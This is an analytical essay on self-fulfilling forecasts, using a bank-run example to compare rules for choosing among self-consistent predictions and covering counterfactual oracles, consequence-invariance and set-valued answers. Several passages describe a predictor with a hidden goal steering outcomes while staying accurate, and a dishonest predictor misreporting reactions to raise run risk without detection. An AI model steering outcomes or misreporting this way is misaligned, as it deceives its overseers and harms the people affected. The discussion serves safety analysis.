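Random announcements are rare, but many organisations keep years of forecasts and outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when the effect of a forecast can be recovered from such records. A predictor usually computes its answer from the data it has about a bank, so two banks with the same data get the same figure. An explanation that attributes every run to the bank's condition then fits the records as well as one that attributes some runs to the newspaper. The paper proves that it is impossible to tell from such records which explanation is right without further assumptions, and identifies three conditions that help.

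One way to measure how much a forecast changes the outcome is to use randomness in the forecasts. Some organisations add noise to protect people's privacy, and an auditor can treat that noise as an experiment, though only for forecasts that the noise could produce. If the forecast affects the outcome only through a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a hospital treats a patient, the auditor can use randomness in the decision instead.

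An auditor can also measure the announcement's effect with a cut-off. If the newspaper prints only "low risk" or "high risk", banks just above and just below the dividing line are nearly identical but get different labels. A jump in the frequency of runs at the line therefore shows the effect of the label. To extend the result to banks far from the line, the auditor must assume that the label adds the same amount to every bank's risk.

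The remaining condition is that the predictor's formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the data on the outcome. Suppose the auditor knows that a bank's share of bad loans, x, directly raises its risk in a straight line, and that the forecast is x² + 0.2x. If outcomes follow 0.4x + 0.5x², the 0.5x² must have come through the forecast, so raising the forecast by one unit raises the outcome by 0.5. The forecast therefore also accounts for 0.1x of the straight part, which leaves 0.3x as the direct effect of the loans. But if the direct effect of bad loans is actually curved, the auditor will wrongly attribute that curve to the forecast.

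Another drawback for an audit is that the basic theorem for this condition assumes the forecast's effect has a constant slope. A straight line crosses the diagonal at most once unless the two coincide, so an auditor who relies on this theorem rules out three separate fixed points by assumption. The result extends to curved effects, but under stronger conditions.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating the effects of forecasts on census data about income. When none of the conditions held, a model that received the old forecasts as an extra input did worse under a new predictor than one that ignored them. When any one condition held, the extra input helped. The researchers recommend using such models only for small changes to an existing predictor. At the bank, small steps away from 0.1 would reveal the slope there but would not show that 0.9 is also self-consistent.

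### Announcing random forecasts to real people

A lender that randomised its credit forecasts would in effect set interest rates by lottery, which, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, regulation does not currently allow. The bank experiment would be worse, because printing 0.767 for 1,350 banks would lead to about 1,065 runs, compared with 135 if the newspaper printed 0.1 for them all. The auditor would have caused about 930 extra runs to measure one point on the curve. Each printed figure would be only about two percentage points from the truth, but honesty towards the readers does not make the experiment acceptable.

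Consent solves part of the problem. Participants in the search experiment knew its purpose, could remove the extension at any time, and risked at most a slightly less convenient page. But depositors who never read the newspaper can't consent to an experiment on its readers, even though they would also lose money if the bank failed. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) that such forecasts place new responsibilities on developers, users and regulators, and that research on the ethics of algorithms has paid little attention to them.

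Telling people about the experiment also changes what it measures. Readers who know that a figure is random have good reason to ignore it, so the auditor would find a flatter curve than ordinary forecasts produce. If the newspaper randomised only a small share of its forecasts, readers would probably keep trusting it, but the auditor would again need a huge number of forecasts to collect enough outcomes. The voting game avoided this problem by misleading its players, but misleading people who stand to lose a few dollars is easier to defend than misleading voters in a real election.

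Editors can still use some safer designs. They can randomly withhold figures where doing so is harmless, or choose at random between real forecasts that disagree. They can also vary a figure within its margin of error, such as by printing 0.08 or 0.12 instead of 0.1. This changes the probability of a run by less than two percentage points, but the auditor would need about 2,800 banks at each figure to distinguish the slope from zero. For announcements as dangerous as 0.767, the auditor will probably have to rely on misprints and software errors like the one in 2018, since studying these errors causes no further runs.

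## Which selection rule could be called neutral?

However the auditor obtains f, three forecasts for the bank are still self-consistent, and the newspaper can print only one. The operator can make that choice checkable by committing to a selection rule before anyone asks the question. The auditor can then check the choice in four steps.

1. The operator publishes the rule and every detail needed to apply it, such as how large a gap to accept, how to break ties, and what to release if there is no fixed point.
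2. The deployment layer records the fixed points it finds, together with the predictor's answers to the hypothetical-announcement queries.
3. The auditor applies the published rule to the recorded list.
4. The auditor compares the result with the figure the newspaper printed.

The operator should choose the rule before seeing the list of fixed points, because someone who has seen the list can find a respectable reason for any answer on it. One could defend 0.1 as the safest forecast, 0.6 as the most cautious, and 0.9 as the result of repeatedly revising 0.7. For the same reason, one rule should cover a whole class of questions. A match in the last step shows that the deployment layer followed the rule, but the check still passes if the predictor has hidden a fixed point.

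Publishing the rule can also change f. If depositors learn that the newspaper always prints its least alarming consistent figure, they may take that figure less seriously. If they ignore the newspaper half the time, as in the earlier example, printing 0.1 leads to a run with probability 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, so 0.1 is no longer self-consistent. The predictor should therefore estimate f for readers who know the rule.

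### What Requirement 5.19 allows

In Bengio and colleagues' design, explicit, audited criteria must govern every selection step outside the predictor (Requirement 5.19). These steps include deciding whether to release an answer, breaking ties between fixed points, and making any other choice among coherent outputs. Acceptable criteria include the training objective, calibration on fixed data, the residual (the gap between the announced and resulting probabilities), fixed test suites, and safety measures based on the predictor's own estimates of harm. For example, the deployment layer may choose the fixed point with the lower predicted probability of a harmful event H.

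Most of these criteria can't be used to choose among the bank's three answers. The training objective, calibration measures and test suites rate a predictor as a whole, and all three answers come from the same predictor. The residual doesn't help either, because it is zero at every exact fixed point.

If the deployment layer can release only multiples of 1/256, the residuals do differ, but choosing the smallest gives the wrong answer. The multiples closest to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all miss their fixed points by the same distance, about 0.0016, and their residuals are 0.0009, 0.0004 and 0.0006. The residual is smallest near 0.6 because the slope of f is closest to 1 there. A rule that minimises the residual would therefore select 0.602, near the fixed point that small errors in f move furthest. Predicted harm is then the only criterion on the list that gives a sensible choice at the bank.

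### Rules that disagree about the bank

If H is the run, the least-harm rule prints 0.1. Several other rules make no mention of harm, and they give different answers.

One candidate is to start at the baseline and revise the forecast until it stops changing. For the bank, a baseline of 0.3 leads to a forecast of 0.1, and a baseline of 0.7 leads to 0.9. Heitzig defends this procedure as part of his proposal to report a set of answers, arguing that someone who honestly starts at the baseline would never reach the other fixed points. He rejects the simpler rule of choosing the nearest stable fixed point. That rule would switch from 0.1 to 0.9 at a baseline of 0.5, which has no significance for how depositors behave, whereas revision switches at 0.6, where the dynamics change. But revision switches just as abruptly, giving a forecast of 0.1 at a baseline of 0.59 and 0.9 at 0.61. The predictor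 usually supplies the baseline, so misreporting it by two percentage points could decide whether the bank survives.

A public lottery between the stable fixed points gives 0.1 or 0.9. The auditor can verify the lottery if the random number comes from a public draw held after the deployment layer has recorded the list of fixed points. For forecasts over many outcomes, even finding one fixed point may be impractical. Farina and Perdomo cite results showing that the general problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known fast general method. Their lottery over successive models avoids this difficulty, but its forecasts are right only on average.

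Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, suggest picking the prediction that commits the least about the future, a rule they describe as blind to consequences. For a yes-or-no event, the natural reading is the answer nearest one half, which in the bank example is the unstable fixed point, 0.6. The rule is less neutral than it sounds, because it systematically favours uncertain worlds. Among honest answers, the one nearest one half has the lowest expected quadratic score, so the rule makes the opposite choice from a predictor that favours predictable worlds.

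The result can also depend on how the question divides the outcomes. If only the stable points 0.1 and 0.9 are eligible, they tie. Suppose the newspaper instead forecasts three outcomes: a run before noon, a run after noon, and no run. If the two kinds of run are equally likely, the candidates become (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The second is much closer to an even spread, so the rule picks the forecast that leads to a 0.9 probability of a run.

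| Rule | Printed figure | Expected runs at 1,000 such banks |
|---|---|---|
| Least predicted harm | 0.1 | 100 |
| Revision from a baseline below 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Revision from a baseline above 0.6 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Equal lottery between the stable points | 0.1 or 0.9 | 500 |
| Nearest to one half | 0.6 | 600 |

An auditor could check compliance with any of these rules equally well, so being checkable does not make a rule neutral.

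### The older problem of choosing an equilibrium

Game theorists have tried to solve a similar problem. Many games have several Nash equilibria, outcomes where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and the theory does not determine which one rational players will reach. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general method for choosing one. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares it with rival methods.

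In a stag hunt, each player chooses between a safe payoff and a risky payoff that grows with the number of others who take the risk. A bank run has this structure if withdrawing is the safe choice and leaving the money in is the risky one. "Everyone withdraws" and "everyone leaves their money in" are both equilibria.

Suppose there are two depositors, and withdrawing pays x, while staying pays 1 if both stay and 0 otherwise. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance criterion selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. A depositor who deviates loses x in a run and 1 − x when both stay, so the criterion selects the run if x² > (1 − x)², which means x > 0.5.

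The theories agree when there are two players but generally disagree when there are more. If three depositors must all stay for anyone to be paid, each theory relies on a different assumption about what a depositor expects the other two to do.

| Theory | Assumed expectation | Selects the run if x is above |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Güth's rule | The other two will both do the same thing | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each of the other two stays with probability 1 − x, independently | 0.38 |
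| Global games | None, one or both of the others will stay, with equal probability | 0.33 |

The second threshold is where x equals the chance that both others stay, (1 − x)². In the third approach, each depositor sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of x. Someone who sees a value above 1 withdraws whatever the others do. Someone who sees a value just below 1 knows that the others may have seen more than 1, so they withdraw too. Staying is always better when x is below 0, so the same reasoning works upwards from there, and the two lines of reasoning meet at a single threshold.

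van Damme and Carlsson find Harsanyi and Selten's rule somewhat ad hoc, because it simply assumes uniform initial beliefs, whereas global games derive beliefs from the information that players receive. But they also show that different kinds of uncertainty about payoffs can lead to very different results. Harsanyi and Selten themselves ranked risk dominance below payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Harsanyi reversed that ranking in 1995.

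These theories predict what players will do without help, so they are more useful for estimating the baseline than for choosing an announcement, which itself affects what depositors expect of each other. Printing whichever forecast matches what depositors would have done anyway could be called neutral, but the theories can disagree about what that is. If x is 0.35, two of them predict that the three depositors would have stayed and one predicts that they would have run.

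### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

The newspaper could avoid the choice by asking only for the baseline, which has a single correct value. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle" for this purpose. It relies on the hidden answers described earlier: in a small, random share of cases, an erasure event hides the answer, and an automatic system scores it against the outcome. In all other cases people read the answer, but the predictor gets no reward. The reward is

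R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, S is a proper scoring rule, F is the outcome and o is the answer. The predictor can earn a reward only when its answer has no readers, so it does best by reporting what it expects in that case, and it gains nothing by influencing people.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

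Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was hidden, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was published, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For the company that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden, the network published a forecast of 6, and the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

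The only self-consistent forecast for that company is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 and a line with slope 0.6 has only one such point. Asking the counterfactual question in this experiment therefore reduced accuracy without removing any choice between self-consistent forecasts. It does remove such a choice in the bank example, where the baseline is 0.3, the newspaper prints 0.3, and the probability of a run becomes 0.246.

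Heitzig objects that the baseline describes a world the reader is not in. This seems decisive for a depositor who wants to know whether her money is safe now that everyone has seen the forecast. It is weaker for a regulator deciding whether to step in. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want warnings that prevent what they predict. A 0.7 forecast of a run is useful if it prompts the regulator to rescue the bank, even though the forecast then turns out to be wrong. But if only depositors read it, it raises the probability of a run to 0.718.

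The choice among self-fulfilling forecasts can also return when there is more than one predictor. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast assumes that nobody will read it but accounts for people reading the other's. The same problem arises with two newspapers if depositors react to either figure according to f when the other is missing. If one newspaper prints q, the other prints f(q), and the first then has to print f(f(q)). Because the bank's f always slopes upward, the two figures are consistent only if both newspapers print 0.1, both print 0.6 or both print 0.9. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the question after an erasure.

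Rubi and Johannes also suggest imagining a world where a simple predictor that gives fixed answers replaces the real one. The real predictor then forecasts what would follow from those answers. This too yields a single result, but somebody has to choose the fixed answer. At the bank, a fixed answer of 0.5 leads to a forecast of 0.476, and 0.7 leads to 0.718.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

Heitzig distinguishes three possible meanings of "unbiased". The first is that the system has nothing left to select. Any fully specified rule meets this condition, including the least-harm rule, so a stricter version is more useful here. It adds that the rule must not depend on how good or bad the outcomes are, so it would give the same figure even if bank runs were desirable.

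The second is that the rule treats outcomes alike when their labels are swapped. At a mirror-image bank, survival behaves exactly as a run does at the original bank, so the self-consistent probabilities of a run are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A rule that selects 0.1 at the original bank should therefore select 0.9 at the mirror-image one. The least-harm rule selects 0.1 at both, so it does not treat the outcomes alike.

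The third is even-handedness between fixed points. Heitzig calls a set of answers even-handed if it contains every fixed point. When the predictor gives only one answer, the closest equivalent is to give each fixed point the same chance of being chosen.

| Rule | Blind to outcomes | Mirrors its answer when outcomes swap | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least predicted harm | No | No | No |
| Revision from the baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
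| Equal lottery between the stable points | Yes | Yes | Only between those points |
| Nearest to one half | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the second kind of neutrality can lead to avoidable bank runs. A bank that is its own mirror image might have fixed points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a baseline of 0.5. If a rule without randomness prints p for this bank, it must print 1 − p for the mirror image. Since the two are the same bank, p must equal 1 − p, so the rule must print 0.5. Half of all such banks would then have runs, although a forecast of 0.1 would have been equally accurate. A rule can avoid this result only by choosing at random or by favoring one outcome over the other.

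### Consequence-invariance and the random walk

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea of relabelling to the predictor itself. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it always gives the relabelled question the same answer as the original:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Their Example 5.6 illustrates this with the random walk mentioned earlier. A whole number z moves up or down by one at each step, and any announced probability of an upward move fulfils itself if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, inclusive. Announcements outside that range count as 1/4 or 3/4, whichever is closer.

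A predictor with the hidden goal of bringing z to 10 could announce 3/4 whenever z is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Starting from 0, z would rise by half a unit per step on average and reach 10 after about 20 steps, and every forecast along the way would be exactly right.

Consequence-invariance rules this out. In the example, swapping up and down preserves all the prior probabilities, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

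Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

Let b(z) = Q(up | z) − 1/2 be the upward push at z. The condition is then b(−z) = −b(z), so the pushes at 5 and −5 must be equal and opposite, and the push at 0 must be zero. The plan to reach 10 violates this condition because its upward push is 1/4 at −5, 0 and 5.

The protection has gaps, some of which Bengio and colleagues point out. A predictor that always pushes z towards 0 satisfies the condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. So does one that always pushes z towards the nearer extreme. In a second example, they remove the special role of 0 by placing the walk on a ring and adding a random offset to the starting position, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular position. They also assume that all deployed predictors are equally likely beforehand. If the prior instead put all its weight on one fixed point, a predictor that always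 announced that point would count as invariant too.

An auditor could test the random walk by asking for Q(up | 5) and Q(up | −5) and checking that they add up to 1. A bank has no such simple test, because the auditor would need a relabelling that exchanges runs and survivals while preserving the probability of everything else in the future, including lawsuits, bailouts and layoffs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour alone. They present it as a specification for the training process, since a finished predictor will break the symmetry whenever its errors are lopsided. The auditor therefore has to examine how the developers trained the predictor. Passing a few symmetry tests is little evidence of quality, because a predictor that answers 1/2 to everything passes them all.

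### Should the rule take harm into account?

Consequence-invariance applies to the predictor and its training, so Bengio and colleagues can combine it with a deployment layer that openly prefers the safer forecast. The case for doing so is strong in the bank example, because printing 0.1 instead of 0.9 prevents 800 runs at a thousand banks without reducing accuracy. An operator who knows this and still applies a blind rule has made a decision that will predictably harm people.

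The main argument against the least-harm rule is that someone has to define harm. Rubi and Johannes note that this brings back the question of what counts as good, which people hoped to avoid by building a mere predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. By that definition, the rule makes the whole system somewhat goal-directed, even if the predictor inside it is not. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition need not be perfect, since it affects only the safety check at deployment and their analysis of the system.

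An imperfect definition of harm matters more when the rule has more answers to choose from. The rule picks from three answers at the bank, but in the random walk, a deployment layer that can release multiples of 1/256 has 129 self-consistent answers at every step. If the designers define harm as z falling below −10, the rule will pick 3/4 every time and drive z upward without limit. This steering is visible, but it is the same kind that consequence-invariance is meant to exclude from the predictor.

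People disagree about harm more in some areas than in others. Hardly anyone wants a bank run, but if a bandwagon effect were strong enough to make two election forecasts self-consistent, each favouring a different candidate, a publisher couldn't choose the "less harmful" one without taking sides. A lottery or revision from the baseline would be easier to defend in that case.

A compromise is to select the forecast with a blind rule and use harm only as a veto. For a bank with a baseline of 0.7, revision leads to a forecast of 0.9, which raises the log-odds of a run by 1.35 compared with printing nothing. If the veto threshold is 1, the deployment layer withholds the forecast and the probability of a run stays at 0.7. Across a thousand such banks, the veto prevents 200 of the 900 runs, whereas the least-harm rule would prevent 800. In exchange, a badly chosen definition of harm can keep the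 newspaper from printing a forecast but can't affect which forecast is selected. That protection seems worth having for an election, but at the banks it means 600 more runs than under the least-harm rule.

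## Can the predictor report a set instead of choosing?

All the rules above make the newspaper print a single figure, so each must discard two of the bank's three self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig proposes that the predictor instead report a set of probabilities, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4", chosen by a rule fixed in advance. This requires a reaction function that also covers sets. Let f(C) be the probability of a run if the newspaper prints the set C. For a set with one member, f({p}) = f(p). Printing the empty set ∅ means printing nothing, so f(∅) is the baseline, a.

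### Why the obvious condition still leaves a choice

The natural way to extend self-consistency to sets is to require that f(C) lie in C, so that the true probability is somewhere in the printed set. Too many sets pass this test. {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, and so does the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives the reader no information. Looking for a smallest passing set, one that lies inside all the others, would still leave the predictor with a choice, because no such set exists. {0.1} and {0.9} have no member in common, and the empty set fails because nothing can lie in it.

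Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition, strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

A strongly self-consistent set consists of exactly the reactions to its own subsets. The empty set is one of these subsets, so the set must contain the baseline, which is the reaction to the empty set. At a bank with a baseline of 0.4, this rules out both {0.1} and {0.9}. A set that contains 0.4 must also contain f(0.4) = 0.355, then f(0.355) = 0.304, and so on down towards 0.1.

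Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the condition, the set of all reactions to subsets of C. The strongly self-consistent sets are the fixed points of F. Enlarging C keeps all its existing subsets, so it never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a least fixed point for any operator with this property on a suitable ordered collection, and the proof for sets of probabilities is short.

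1. Consider every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Let M be the part that all these sets have in common. M lies inside each C, so F(M) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every such C, F(M) lies inside M.
3. Applying F again, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is itself one of the sets from step 1, and M must lie inside it.
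4. M and F(M) lie inside each other, so they are equal. Every other fixed point also appears in step 1 and therefore contains M.

The predictor reports the set M. The proof doesn't assume that f is continuous, so a set-valued answer exists even where no single forecast could be right.

One can also build the answer by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. With a baseline of 0.4, the first round gives {0.4} and the second gives {0.355, 0.4}. The third adds 0.304 and the reaction to the pair {0.355, 0.4}, but the bank's curve doesn't determine that reaction because the curve covers only single figures. The set can have up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members in the first five rounds. Heitzig proves that the process converges to the least fixed point if f is continuous and the rule allows only closed sets, which contain every value that their members approach. Without the restriction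 to closed sets, the answer could leave out 0.1, because the revised forecasts approach 0.1 but never reach it.

If announcements have no effect, as with a forecast of rain, every reaction is the same number and the predictor reports that number alone.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

The answer is much simpler if the rule allows only intervals and two conditions hold. First, the reaction to single figures must be continuous and never fall as the figure rises. Second, the reaction to an interval must lie between the lowest and highest reactions to the single figures in it, which Heitzig calls the no-overshoot condition. The least self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated revision reaches from there (Heitzig, Theorem 13).

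Under these conditions, one application of the operator turns an interval from l to u into

[min(a, f(l)), max(a, f(u))]

So one end stays at the baseline while the other follows the revised forecasts. The bank's curve rises everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and the process stays within that range.

| Round | Baseline 0.4 | Baseline 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 only | 0.7 only |
| 2 | 0.355 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.718 |
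| 3 | 0.304 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.250 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.759 |
| Limit | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Intervals also help where f jumps. In the earlier example, a central bank guarantees deposits when the published risk exceeds 0.5. A run has probability 0.7 after a low forecast and 0.2 after a high one, so no single number is a correct forecast. If the baseline is 0.7, the least interval is 0.2 to 0.7, provided that reactions to intervals don't overshoot.

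The interval can't run to the nearest stable fixed point instead. At a baseline of 0.55, that point is 0.9, but f(0.55) is 0.538, which lies outside the interval from 0.55 to 0.9.

As with the rule of revising from the baseline, whoever sets or estimates the baseline has some influence over the answer. A baseline of 0.59 gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.59, while a baseline of 0.61 gives 0.61 to 0.9. The auditor can test a baseline by withholding the figure from randomly chosen banks, but needs about 2,400 of them to estimate the baseline with a standard error of one percentage point.

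### The startup example

Heitzig's own example concerns a founder who reacts to a forecast about a startup. The self-consistent single answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 0.8 is unstable, and the baseline is 0.4. A vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards 0.4. If m is the midpoint of the announced range, w is its width and g is the reaction to a single figure, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

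If the founder hears "0.1 to 0.9", for instance, the outcome has a probability of about 0.41.

When any closed set is allowed, the least fixed point consists of every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated values above that, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. A finer grid produces more gaps, so rounding doesn't cause them. The set contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the baseline lies below the unstable point and the revised forecasts drift down. When only intervals are allowed, the same reaction function gives 0.1 to 0.4, which has no gaps but still excludes 0.8 and 0.9.

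Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single answer. In the startup example, it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Unlike the least set, this variant does not depend on which side of the unstable point the baseline falls on, but it requires a complete list of fixed points. Heitzig leaves open which of the two is the better standard.

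### Making the calculation finite

A computer can't search all possible sets, so Heitzig rounds them outwards to members of a finite family. For a single probability, the family can be all intervals whose ends are multiples of 1/n, and rounding moves each end by at most 1/n. For d quantities, he uses polytopes (shapes with flat faces) whose faces have directions and positions from a fixed list. A whole number k sets how fine the list is. Every convex set then lies within a distance of 3d/k of its rounded version, and the computed answer is self-consistent to within the same distance.

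For two probabilities and a precision of 0.01, k must be 600. The calculation is then guaranteed to stop within about two trillion steps, and each step has to consider every smaller set inside the current one. The interval rule for a single probability takes far less computation because it needs only the sequence of revised forecasts.

The rounded answer always contains the exact one, so it never overstates precision. But the error bound doesn't guarantee that the two are close. Suppose the bank's baseline is 0.599 and the system works in multiples of 1/256. The exact interval is 0.1 to 0.599. Rounding raises the upper end to 0.602, just past the unstable point, and it then keeps climbing until the system reports roughly 0.098 to 0.902. An auditor who saw only the rounded answer would learn little about the bank.

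### What an auditor gains

Heitzig's rule does not refer to which outcome is better, and it always gives the same answer for the same f. Once the operator has chosen between the least set and the even-handed variant, the only choice left is the family of allowed sets. The rule also specifies the starting value and search method, which Oesterheld and colleagues note can otherwise determine the result. It is therefore a good candidate for the written selection criteria that an audit needs.

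The interval rule also lets the auditor skip most of the search for fixed points. At a baseline of 0.4, the interval depends only on f between 0.1 and 0.4. If the predictor understates f by 0.023 everywhere, the bank's two upper fixed points disappear, but the interval only changes from 0.1–0.4 to about 0.07–0.4. The rule is much less robust at a baseline of 0.7, where the same error makes the revised forecasts fall to about 0.07, and the newspaper prints 0.07 to 0.7 instead of 0.7 to 0.9.

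Reporting a set makes the answer less precise, even when the predictor has nothing to choose between. One of the fictional companies in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment had a baseline of 6 and only one self-consistent forecast, 10.5. Under the interval rule, the predictor would report "6 to 10.5". An operator could reserve sets for questions with several fixed points, but the auditor would again need to know that the list of fixed points is complete.

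A wide answer is also hard to refute. If the newspaper prints "0.1 to 0.4" for each of a thousand banks, any number of runs from 100 to 400 agrees with the forecast.

### What readers do with a range

A depositor who would withdraw if the risk exceeded 0.2 can act on a forecast of 0.1, but a forecast of "0.1 to 0.4" doesn't settle her decision. Some decision theorists would have her average the possibilities, while others would have her prepare for the worst. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) found that people leaned towards the worst case. Participants saw several temperature forecasts and decided whether to spend $1,000 on blankets for alpacas or risk losing $5,000 if it froze. When the forecasts were evenly spread, participants put only about a quarter of the weight on the most favourable one, whether they saw all the forecasts or only the outer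 bounds.

If depositors read ranges the same way, they will treat "0.1 to 0.4" roughly like a forecast of 0.325. The example below applies this to a bank with a baseline of 0.4.

| Printed answer | Single figure with the same effect | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 (least interval) | 0.325 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (even-handed interval) | 0.7 | 0.72 |

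The even-handed interval would cause more runs than silence, even though it favours none of the fixed points. The weights may be different for depositors than for blanket buyers, but the table shows why choosing the set by a neutral rule doesn't make the set's effects neutral.

Other research supports this. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study by Johnson and Slovic in which people read that a chemical in drinking water gave them a cancer risk of 1 in a million, but that the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest figure was the correct one. This alone wouldn't violate the no-overshoot condition, since a depositor who believes the top of the range reacts as she would if given only that figure. The condition fails if the range itself frightens her. That seems possible, because *Effects of communicating uncertainty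 descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization, and risk protection* reports that people often attribute experts' uncertainty to incompetence or self-interest.

When most of the forecasts clustered near one end, many participants in the study by Sarma and colleagues followed the cluster and discounted the outlier. A newspaper that lists 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 may therefore get a different reaction from one that prints "0.1 to 0.9", so the operator has to fix the layout in advance too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends giving a central estimate alongside a range, because people tend to focus on one end. For the bank, giving a central estimate would bring back the choice that the set was meant to remove.

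Reporting a range can help a forecaster's reputation. *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) found that people who judged mock intelligence forecasts in hindsight tended to blame the source less and trust it more if it had given a range. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared single inflation forecasts with fan charts, which shade the likely range around a central line, in an experiment with 1,600 people in Britain. People who saw a single forecast initially had expectations slightly closer to the central bank's, but those who saw a fan chart moved away less after the forecast turned out wrong. Unlike Heitzig's set, however, a fan chart shows which values are more likely. Wide ranges may also reduce trust, since *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may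 respond better to narrow numerical ranges than to wide ones.

### When the system must release one number

The deployment layer in the design by Bengio and colleagues releases a single number, and Heitzig acknowledges that this doesn't match reporting a set. Reducing the set to one number largely undoes the proposal. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4, printing its midpoint, 0.25, makes the probability of a run 0.20. The only self-consistent number in the interval is 0.1, and a system that always prints the lower end is following the earlier rule of revising from the baseline.

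Sets may be more useful inside the deployment layer. Heitzig suggests letting the predictor report a range for the probability of harm. The system could then release an answer if even the top of that range is acceptable, and otherwise withhold it or refer the decision to someone else. The newspaper could print 0.1 and give the full range to a regulator, who is better able than a depositor to use it.

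### The reaction function still comes from the predictor

Training a predictor to report sets honestly would be difficult. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites a 2012 proof by Seidenfeld and co-authors that scoring rules for such forecasts must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Heitzig avoids the problem by asking the predictor only for ordinary probabilities, each conditional on the newspaper printing a given set. Ordinary scoring rules apply to those probabilities, and a separate search uses them to build the set.

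But allowing intervals gives the predictor many more untested questions to answer. With two decimal places, there are 101 possible single figures and 5,151 possible intervals, and printing one interval shows only the outcome for that interval. If the no-overshoot condition holds, only the single figures need to be checked, but the auditor can confirm the condition only by learning how people react to ranges.

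A dishonest predictor can also still steer the outcome. Suppose it favours runs and the baseline is 0.4. If it overstates f between 0.4 and 0.6 by an amount that peaks just above 0.045, the revised forecasts climb instead of falling, and the newspaper prints "0.4 to 0.9" instead of "0.1 to 0.4". If depositors lean towards the worst case as before, the probability of a run rises from 0.27 to about 0.80. Since 0.80 is inside the printed interval, the outcomes don't reveal that the predictor misreported f.

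Honest errors can do similar damage. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study a different kind of set, which lists possible outcomes and should contain the actual one with a chosen frequency. When the forecast is a single probability, their measure of sensitivity, L, is the steepest slope of f, about 1.25 for the bank. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method that learns from a limited number of outcomes can guarantee, for all populations with that sensitivity, both the chosen frequency and a set that ever excludes anything. Below 1 a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9.

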